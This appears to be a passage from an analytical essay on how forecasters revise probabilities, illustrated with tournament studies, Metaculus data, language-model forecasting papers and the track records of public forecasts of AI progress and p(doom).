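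Most real revisions fall between these cases, because the forecaster moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The next table assumes that the evidence justifies a move from 30% to either 20% or 40%.

| How far the forecaster moves | Forecasts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30% | 0.2100 |
| Half as far as justified | 25% or 35% | 0.2025 |
| As far as justified | 20% or 40% | 0.2000 |
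| Twice as far | 10% or 50% | 0.2100 |
| Three times as far | 0% or 60% | 0.2400 |

Revising a forecast half as far as the evidence justifies achieves three-quarters of the possible gain in accuracy. Revising it twice as far as the evidence justifies leaves it no more accurate than if the forecaster had ignored the evidence.

Averaging scores over time also rewards effort. If two people have equally good judgement but one updates daily and the other monthly, the monthly forecaster will score worse because some of their forecasts are weeks old. An employer choosing between them might prefer to compare them only on days when both made a new forecast. But a reader who finds an old p(doom) in a list of current ones has to rely on it, so for that reader the penalty for outdated forecasts is appropriate.

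### Small steps in a four-year tournament

Atanasov and colleagues studied a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers made more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions, such as whether a particular leader would lose power by a given date. The main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone, did not see each other's forecasts, and revised their own on at least ten questions.

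The researchers used three measures of how people update their forecasts. Frequency is the number of different forecasts a person makes on a question, including the first. Magnitude is the average size of the changes. Confirmation is the share of forecasts in which the person re-enters their previous number. Someone who forecasts 25%, confirms it, then moves to 45% and then 9% has a frequency of three, a magnitude of 28 points and a confirmation rate of one in four.

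The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, 20 points apart. The researchers measured each person's habits on half of their questions and accuracy on the other half, so that what happened on a question couldn't affect both measures. The table gives the scores they predicted for an untrained forecaster with one unusual habit and two average ones. These are Brier scores on a scale double the usual one, so always answering 50% scores 0.5. A forecaster with average habits scores 0.36.

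| Habit | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of confirmations | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

People who made small, frequent changes to their forecasts did best. Their average score was 0.29, compared with 0.43 for people who made large, infrequent changes, where lower is better. They were also better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

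Making small changes and updating often seem to help for different reasons. People who made small changes were already more accurate with their first forecast, so they had less to correct. People who updated often started out no more accurate than anyone else but had the most accurate final forecasts. They also logged in more and clicked on more news links, while people who made small changes did not read more news than others.

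Telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the changes made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% improved scores by just 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones.

Yet the same people's probabilities moved more in total than their initial uncertainty justified. The excess was more than ten times as large among those who made big changes as among those who made small ones. Both findings can be true if people started too confident. Someone who says 5% when the evidence supports 30% is claiming to be nearly certain, and will later have to move a long way even without overreacting to any news. A public forecaster whose p(doom) rises from 1% to 10% may likewise have started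 with an overconfident estimate and then responded sensibly to the latest evidence.

The tournament's organisers also randomly assigned about half the participants to roughly an hour of training in finding base rates, combining sources and updating on new information. The training improved accuracy by about 8–10%. It also reduced the average change from 22 points to 19, although nobody had told the trainees to make smaller changes. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller changes account for 29% of the improvement in accuracy. That estimate is less certain than the effect of the training, because the organisers randomised the training but not the size of the changes.

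Small, frequent revisions are most useful as a sign of accuracy when a forecaster has no track record. Controlling for past accuracy weakened the link between small revisions and accuracy by about three-quarters, and the link between frequent revisions and accuracy by about half. People who publish a p(doom) usually have no relevant record, so the way they revise it might be especially informative. The size of a quarterly update like the AI Futures Project's can't be compared directly with that of a single revision in the tournament, though, because the update may combine a dozen small changes of mind.

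### Reacting too much to weak news and too little to strong news

Whether people revise too much or too little depends partly on how informative the news is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) tested 500 people on a simple task with a known right answer. Participants started with two equally likely possibilities, then received a signal favoring one of them. If the signal was right 60% of the time, they should have given that possibility a 60% chance.

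The researchers tried 16 levels of reliability. People moved too far after signals that were right less than 60% of the time, and not far enough after signals that were right more than two-thirds of the time. The fitted curve crosses from overreaction to underreaction at 64%. It takes the strength of a signal to be its log odds, S, and gives people's perception of that strength as 0.88 × S^0.76. This produces the following answers:

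| How often the signal is right | Correct new probability | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 95% | 88% |

With the weakest signals, people treated the evidence as about twice as strong as it was, which is the amount of overreaction that removes all the benefit of updating. The error from one such signal may be only one percentage point, but these errors can add up for someone who follows AI closely and may react to several weak signals a day. Ten independent signals that are each right 51% of the time, all pointing the same way, should move a forecaster from 50% to 60%. Doubling the strength of each would move them to about 69%. The real effect may be smaller, because Augenblick and colleagues also found that people give too little weight to the number of signals.

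From the outside, someone with these tendencies could pass for a skilled forecaster, because they would make frequent revisions and few large ones.

The researchers found a similar pattern in more than five million sports bets and four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the result was far off and each day's news revealed little about it. In the options market, prices moved too little in roughly the last two weeks, when news was much more informative. AI forecasts may also move too much, since most of them concern events years away. But prices reflect traders' appetite for risk as well as their beliefs, so the laboratory results are cleaner evidence about how people update their beliefs.

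### Movement and accuracy on Metaculus

In March 2023 an independent analyst compared belief movement with accuracy on Metaculus, using the crowd's forecasts from the second half of each question's life. Across 1,374 resolved questions, the crowd tended to score worse when its forecast had moved more, with a correlation of 0.26. The correlation was almost the same for excess movement, the amount by which belief movement exceeds uncertainty reduction. For the 33 questions about AI, the correlations were 0.28 for movement and 0.36 for excess movement.

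One reader remarked that, taken at face value, this result would mean updating is useless or even harmful. Others offered explanations that don't imply this. Some questions are harder than others, and surprising news changes the forecast and makes earlier forecasts look bad. People may also update most on subjects they care about, where they are more likely to be biased. Early and late forecasters may also have disagreed with each other.

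The correlation could appear even if everyone updated perfectly. Suppose a crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 10% chance, then learns all ten outcomes at once.

| | Number of questions | Initial Brier score | Movement | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event does not happen | 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| The event happens | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | +0.72 |

Excess movement averages zero, as it should for a coherent crowd. Yet the one surprising outcome produces both the most movement and the worst score. The Metaculus data are messier, but the same effect must be present there, so the correlation between movement and poor scores is weak evidence about whether people should have updated less.

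Comparing early forecasts with late ones is a better way to tell whether updating helps. The crowd's average score improved from 0.145 a year before questions resolved to 0.092 at resolution. The two averages cover different sets of questions, but the improvement would be hard to explain if updating made forecasts worse.

The result for AI questions is especially weak. The analyst tested 17 possible correlates of accuracy, and only excess movement reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 17 tests, about one should reach it by chance. The crowd's AI forecasts moved about 50% more than its uncertainty fell, compared with 25% for all questions, but neither excess was clear enough to rule out coherent updating. Metaculus has objected to judging its AI forecasts from a small subset of its questions, and reports that those forecasts clearly outperform simple baselines.

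### What language models do when they revise

Revisions are easier to study in language models than in people because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a piece of news, while a person who has read the news can't forget it. Researchers can also ask the model twice with no new information to see how much of a change is random.

*The Corroboration Illusion*, a 2026 paper on how news affects model forecasts, reports that running a small model twice changed its forecast by six percentage points on average. In 12% of cases, the forecast flipped for no reason.

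This noise barely reduces accuracy. If the errors follow a bell curve, a six-point average difference between runs adds a variance of about 0.003 to each forecast and worsens the Brier score by the same amount. But someone who reran the model weekly for a year would record about 0.29 of belief movement from noise alone, more than any coherent forecast should average before the question resolves. A series can therefore fail a test of coherence badly even though its individual forecasts are nearly as accurate as they would be without the noise.

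*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) compared language models' revisions with those of the Metaculus crowd. It tested small models, with up to eight billion parameters, on 1,613 cases that paired 203 questions with news reports. The models generally changed their probabilities less than the crowd did. Even the best model matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or no real change) only 35% of the time.

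The models did better when they had to give only the direction of the change, and one of them agreed with the crowd in nearly 49% of cases. Its answers apparently reflected some of what the news meant, but it could not turn that into a suitable change in probability. The two larger models did worse when they had all the earlier news as well as the latest report, and they more often changed their forecasts when the crowd had not.

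Yuan and colleagues used the crowd as their standard because judging a revision by the final outcome can reward a lucky guess. If a model raises its forecast to 100% on thin evidence and the event happens, its score improves. This is a fair objection to scoring a single revision, but over many questions such jumps worsen the Brier score. The crowd is also an imperfect standard, since its forecast may have changed because of a different report or because new people joined.

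Larger models may not have the same faults, but a more recent paper, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs during a conversation or task.

Making a model apply Bayes' rule explicitly does not always improve its forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that keeps a running probability and a summary of its evidence. In one version, the model estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were or were not going to happen, and a formula calculated the new probability. This was less accurate than letting the model revise the probability by judgement. The accuracy of Bayes' rule depends on the likelihoods put into it, which is also a problem for people who calculate a p(doom) from guessed likelihoods.

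In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) made an AI forecaster set out the steps from its evidence to its probability, which improved both its accuracy and its calibration. Setting out the steps also lets a reader see which piece of evidence caused a revision.

New evidence seems to matter more than the amount of updating. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays events from prediction markets and has models forecast at several points. Across 12 models, forecasts improved more at steps where more new evidence had appeared. Models that noted more recent evidence also tended to improve more, although all 12 remained less accurate than the market. *FutureSim* (2026) instructs AI forecasters to change a prediction only if they find specific new evidence.

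Even real news can make a forecast worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models sometimes gave too much weight to the latest reports, relied on rumours, or lost track of the question's definition. People who forecast AI can lose track of the definition too. For example, a story about an impressive coding agent may raise someone's probability of "general AI" even if the question requires a robot.

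### What a steady or unsteady forecast can mean

A forecaster's p(doom) may stay at 20% for three years because little has happened to change it, because the forecaster has stopped paying attention, or because they have seen important news and refused to change the estimate. Readers can't tell which from the published number alone.

A forecaster's estimate may stay the same because the evidence balanced out, because they refused to move, or because they weren't paying attention. Their explanations can help distinguish these cases. Someone who has been paying attention should be able to name evidence that pointed each way and explain why it roughly balanced. Refusal to move is easier to spot if the forecaster said in advance what would change their mind and it then happened. Inattention is the most likely explanation when an old figure appears in a new list and nobody has asked the forecaster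 about it since. In the tournament, people who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate, so a statement that "my estimate is unchanged" is weak evidence of accuracy by itself.

Large revisions are just as ambiguous, because they may come from important news, a forecaster's moods, or a different question. If the cause is news, other forecasters who did not already know it should move in the same direction, though perhaps by different amounts. Revisions caused by mood tend to reverse for no reason. If the question changed, the wording usually shows it, for example through a new milestone, a new assumption about regulation, or a different group of respondents.

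A series of forecasts can also move smoothly because the forecaster is late to respond to new information. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares an hourly American weather forecast with prices on the prediction market Kalshi. When the two disagreed, the weather forecast moved towards the market about four times as far as the market moved towards the forecast. In Chicago, when the official forecast changed by 1°F, the market moved by a total of only 0.02°F around the time of publication, because traders had already taken account of the information.

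Each revision to the weather forecast might look like a careful response to new data, even though anyone watching the market could have predicted its direction. AI forecasters' revisions may be similarly predictable when they gradually move towards an estimate that better-informed people have held for months. But agreement with insiders is a less reliable standard than a market on tomorrow's temperature, where bets are settled the next day.

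### A check for any published series

A reader with a list of someone's past forecasts can make five checks.

1. **Is it the same question?** Compare the event, deadline, assumptions and respondents. If the series consists of dates, convert them to the probability of arrival by one fixed year.
2. **How much has it moved?** Add up the squared changes and compare the total with the fall in p(1 − p) from the first forecast to the last. The two should be equal on average.
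3. **How much could be noise?** If the forecaster admits that the number varies by a few points with their mood, ignore changes of that size.
4. **Could anyone have predicted the changes?** Look for rises that usually reverse, or for repeated moves towards estimates that other people had already published.
5. **What prompted each large change?** Look for a dated piece of evidence, and check whether the forecaster could have known about it at the time of the previous forecast.

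The Metaculus date for the first general AI system is a useful test case. The table converts its medians into rough probabilities, assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival.

| Reading | Median date | Implied chance by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2025 | July 2032 | 52% |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 48% |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 49% |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 52% |
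| July 2026 | October 2032 | 51% |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | 66% |

The squared changes add up to 0.025, and p(1 − p) also fell by 0.025, from 0.250 to 0.224, so the series passes the second check almost perfectly. Nearly all the movement came from the final jump of 15 points, which is too large to dismiss as ordinary fluctuation in the crowd's forecast.

The perfect result on the second check is weaker evidence than it looks, because a change from exactly 50% always produces equal movement and uncertainty reduction, whatever caused it, and this series stayed close to 50% until the end. The check is more informative for forecasts nearer 0% or 100%, such as most estimates of p(doom). The first and fifth checks matter more here, and the series does poorly on both because newcomers may account for much of the jump.

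The fourth check can also mislead. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes testing whether a forecaster's current probability predicts its next change. If high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, the forecaster is probably becoming entrenched. If probabilities tend to move toward the middle instead, the forecaster may have been overreacting.

Noise in published forecasts can look like overreaction. If someone's credence is always 20% but they once publish 25%, their next figure will probably be lower, and they will seem to be correcting an excessive rise even though their belief never changed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) makes this point about tests of AI systems and finds that noise also distorts measures of belief movement. Anyone who runs the fourth check should therefore estimate the noise first, for instance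 by asking the forecaster for a second answer before any new evidence arrives. With only four or five published forecasts, none of these checks can establish whether someone is a good forecaster, but they can show which changes need an explanation.

### Do short questions tell us about long ones?

Half the questions in the tournament lasted 81 days or less. A question about AI catastrophe by 2100 has about 27,000 days to run, more than 300 times as long. The link between small revisions and accuracy may not hold for such a long question, though the arithmetic of scoring and coherence still applies.

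The size of a reasonable revision depends on how much of the total evidence has arrived. A forecast that starts at 10% should have an average lifetime movement, measured as the sum of its squared changes, of 0.09. If the evidence about catastrophe by 2100 arrives evenly, the expected movement is about 0.0012 a year, equivalent to one change of three and a half points. The tournament's superforecasters typically changed a forecast by 11 points at a time. One such change equals about ten years of expected movement on the question about 2100, but would be unremarkable on a question lasting three months.

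However, the evidence about AI probably won't arrive evenly. If the next ten years settle most of the question, the annual allowance rises to about 0.009, enough for one change of nine or ten points. Someone who expects superhuman AI soon should therefore make larger revisions to their p(doom) for 2100 than someone who expects it in the 2070s, even if both currently say 10%.

Part of the advantage of frequent updating also disappears on long questions. Most of the tournament questions were about whether something would happen by a deadline, and usually it did not. People who lowered their forecasts as the deadline approached improved their scores without learning anything new about the event. On the question about 2100, a year without the event lowers a 10% forecast by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

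Atanasov and colleagues also separated the tournament's deadline questions on which nothing happened from all the others, which included those where something changed. On the others, the link between small revisions and accuracy was only about a third as strong and could have been due to chance. Only 165 people had answered enough of these questions, so the study could easily have missed a real link. This matters for AI forecasts because, if AI does transform the world within a few years, they will belong with the questions where something changed.

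The researchers warn that their results may not apply in areas such as sport or clinical trials, where a few events reveal most of the answer and large shifts are common. They think a lack of large shifts is unlikely to explain their findings, because their questions covered upheavals such as the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. Evidence about AI seems to come in both small and large pieces. Benchmark scores and company announcements appear every week, while a report like METR's on Anthropic is rare and can justify a large revision.

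A good first forecast may also be harder to make about AI. The people who made small revisions owed much of their success to good first forecasts, and the training taught people to look for base rates. A forecaster can look up how often heads of state lose power in a given year, but there is no comparable record for superintelligent AI. A series of small revisions to a p(doom) could therefore mean either that the first estimate was good or that the forecaster has stayed close to a poor one.

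Tournament forecasters also got regular feedback, which people forecasting for 2100 will not get. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, people with more practice at the task made smaller errors with both weak and strong signals. Someone who has revised a p(doom) fifty times has had plenty of practice at revising without ever finding out whether the revisions were right.

Metaculus provides some evidence on questions that ran longer than those in the tournament. In 2023, the crowd's average Brier score three years before resolution was 0.133, slightly better than its score one year before resolution, but only 57 questions had been open long enough to be included. Five years before resolution, the average was 0.278, worse than always answering 50%, and it came from eight questions.

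## Track records on AI progress, and their bearing on catastrophe estimates

Forecasts about the year 2100 can't be checked for decades, but many forecasts about what AI can do have already been resolved, and most of those underestimated progress. People who expected fast progress have the better record so far. A follow-up to a large forecasting tournament held in 2022 found no link between accuracy and estimates of risk, though readers may be inclined to trust the high estimates of p(doom) that some of these people give.

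### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against events since spring 2025. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were the main group that overestimated it. The table shows some of the forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

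| Measure | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Well below Todd's on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |
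| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd wrote in October, before most of these deadlines, which favours his conclusion. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for December could already be proved too low by October, but not too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. However, timing can't explain the FrontierMath result, because AI passed his figure for the end of 2026 a year early.

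Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, and the fast trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. A score that has just doubled from 2% to 4% may be about to double again to 8%, but someone who expects it to gain another two points will forecast 6%.

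He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given. The other two forecasts were far too low. If he meant each range to have a 90% chance of containing the answer, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five only about 8% of the time. With 80% ranges, the figure is about 26%. Both calculations treat the five questions as independent, but a single surprise about the speed of AI would affect nearly all of them.

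Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. This is a generous standard, since it allows events to take three times as long as forecast. But an error of a year is small next to the errors that researchers made about mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

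The best forecasters were still making the same kind of error in the summer of 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters then gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that such forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Experts disagree about what this means. Some count the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 as one large miss, because AI's abilities tend to improve together, and note that events to which a good forecaster gives a 5% chance sometimes happen. Others suspect that the forecasting method that usually works best, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusts a little for the present, fails for AI. The people who did well on AI relied instead on a big idea, that more computing power keeps producing more capable systems.

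If past forecasts of AI progress were too low because of a single large error, forecasters shouldn't expect to repeat it. If their method is at fault, they should expect their next forecasts to be too low as well, and under the martingale property they should raise those forecasts now.

### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the best AI at the end of the year, and in March she withdrew the forecast. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours because progress seemed to have sped up.

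METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, which she had given well under a 20% chance seven weeks earlier.

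The measurement behind this revision was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 might have been barely better than its predecessor, or it might already have passed the top of Cotra's range. The next table projects the low end, the estimate and the high end over the remaining ten months, using a doubling time of four months for recent progress and seven months for the older trend.

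| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | After ten months, doubling every 4 months | After ten months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 30 hours | 14 hours |
| 12 hours | 68 hours | 32 hours |
| 66 hours | 373 hours | 178 hours |

If the faster trend continued, even the lowest value would end the year above 24 hours, so Cotra had good reason to drop her January median. Her new figure of 100 hours is harder to support from the time horizon alone, because reaching it from 12 hours would take a doubling every 3.3 months. But she also had evidence from longer tasks. METR's tests included 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

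The new forecast may be impossible to score. Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR could write enough long tasks to measure AI systems through the end of 2026. She also questioned whether a horizon of several weeks means much, because people can usually split a month-long project into shorter pieces. An AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might keep a much larger project going by assigning pieces to copies of itself, though she thought this probably wouldn't fully work.

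The word "again" in Cotra's title refers to earlier misses. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of her older "bio anchors" model, which forecast advanced AI from the growth of computing power. Her forecasts of company spending and the price of computing were close. But she had assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. She had based the 30% figure mainly on one study of an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the improvements, and she had said she trusted this input least.

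### The grading of *AI 2027*

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, ahead of the scenario's prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Progress was also slower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark. They expected a best score of 88%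 by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 81%. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but a scorecard that included this benchmark would look less one-sided than Todd's.

When the authors graded their own predictions, some of their choices changed the result a lot. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each subject before combining the subjects. If they had counted every prediction equally, the mean pace would have been 75% and the median 84%. To show why this matters, the next table stretches the time from publication in April 2025 to the scenario's year of runaway progress, January to December 2027.

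| Pace | Runaway progress begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 100% (as in the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |

The forecasters expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so they moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

An error in a graph that the authors shared in 2025 affected another grade. The time horizon had grown at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model that matched the scenario's dates. A critic could fairly judge the forecast by the graph, since that is what readers saw.

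The grade for coding uplift depended on the choice of starting point. After a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, the authors decided that they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the start of the year, so measured progress was almost zero, though they believed AI had improved a good deal. In a later reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) suggested that using the old starting point had "arguably" made the grade too harsh.

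Nothing here suggests that the authors graded themselves generously, since they chose 65% as their headline figure when they could have defended 84%, but an outside grader would be more convincing. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, relying partly on the authors' own figures. His revenue comparison doesn't depend on their grading. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

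*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* repeated the exercise in August and put the pace at 70–90%. If both grades used the same method, this was a big change, because events in the first seven and a half months of 2026 must have moved at almost exactly the scenario's speed to raise the average since publication from 65% to 80%, the midpoint of the new range.

The forecasters' median dates were later than the scenario's, so they expected progress to be slower than in the scenario. Progress at 65% or even 80% of the scenario's pace is therefore only weak evidence against their forecasts.

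### Which of a reviser's forecasts counts?

In January, Cotra forecast a 20% chance that the time horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year. Her March post implies a much higher probability, say 95%. If the horizon does pass 40 hours, her Brier score will depend on which forecast is scored.

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Only the first forecast counts | 0.640 |
| Only the last forecast counts | 0.003 |
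| Average over every day from 14 January to 31 December | 0.093 |

Cotra is a bad forecaster under the first rule and an almost perfect one under the second. The first rule gives no credit for learning, so forecasters who admit a mistake score no better than those who stay silent. The second gives forecasters a reason to wait until the answer is nearly known. Forecasting tournaments use the daily average, which gives credit for a correction in proportion to how early it came, so Cotra's early correction would count in her favor.

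Even an early correction may show little skill. METR's new result was public by March, so Cotra deserves credit only for what she added to it. The fairest comparison is with other forecasts made on the same day, including a simple extension of the trend. Todd's corrected forecasts at the end of 2025 should be tested the same way, because by then extending the trend in recent benchmark scores would also have led to a forecast of fast progress.

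Public forecasters can also choose which of their forecasts to remind people of. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster who tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. His method did not work especially well, but he became famous by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. Forecasters who revise often have more forecasts to choose from. Kokotajlo has at different times given 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 as his median year for AGI. If AGI arrives in any of those years, an admirer can cite a forecast that named the right year, and a critic can cite one that was two or three years off.

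Kokotajlo and his colleagues deserve credit for publishing the whole list of forecasts. A reader could make it a proper test by deciding which forecast to score before the outcome is known, for example the one that was current two years before the event.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Over four stages, they were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The institute's research director said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people who debate policy rarely state the probability they start from. He said the tournament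 would put both groups' beliefs on record, although both might be wrong.

The superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2030, and a 2.1% chance by 2100. They gave it a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century. The experts were considerably more worried about AI than the superforecasters were.

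Some participants criticised the tournament in comments on Astral Codex Ten. One said that the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, and that only about a third of the group had joined the discussion. A biology expert admitted copying other people's answers on AI and wished there had been fewer questions. Another participant complained that many of the people worried about AI knew little about machine learning. These are the recollections of a few people who chose to comment, but they suggest that participants put less thought into the AI estimates than the organisers intended.

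By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI progress that later occurred. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
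| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The results surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. All four happened because language models improved faster than either group expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by somewhere between two and four to one. Multiplying the last column gives about 65 to one, but that ratio would be right only if the four results were independent.

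The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute considered all 38 questions across every subject, and the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was too small to distinguish from chance. The superforecasters had not doubted all new technology, since both they and the experts were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

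Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule.

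### Does accuracy go with higher or lower estimates of risk?

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently have a higher or lower p(doom) than the least accurate quarter. The superforecasters' record in this tournament therefore gives no particular support to Carissa Véliz's claim in her book that they were probably closer to the truth about catastrophe.

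The study could have missed a real link. It measured accuracy across many subjects, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have nothing to do with skill at forecasting AI. Four AI benchmarks are too few to rank individuals on AI alone. Participants' scores were also close together, which makes it hard to detect what accuracy correlates with. The next large group of answers will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

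Even a perfect record of forecasting AI's abilities would test only part of a p(doom). If a forecaster in 2022 gave dangerously capable AI a 40% chance of existing by 2100, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, their p(doom) was 0.40 × 5%, or 2%. If four years of fast progress then persuaded them that such AI was certain to arrive, their estimate would rise to 5%. In general, when a forecaster gives the technology a probability p of arriving, evidence about its arrival alone can raise their p(doom) by at most a factor of 1/p, here 2.5.

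If another forecaster says 20%, the rest of the disagreement is about what happens once the technology exists, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument in 2023 thought dangerous systems were more likely to arrive than he did, but their overall estimate was much lower. A forecaster who thinks an early arrival would leave too little time to prepare should raise the 5% as well, but no benchmark has tested that judgement.

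A reader of the *AI 2027* grades also noticed that the authors could grade their numbers for revenue and benchmarks, but not the scenario's claims about whether AI systems were "aligned", meaning that they really had the aims their developers intended. The reader argued that nobody can mark such a claim as correct until something goes badly wrong.

### Ten years without a disaster

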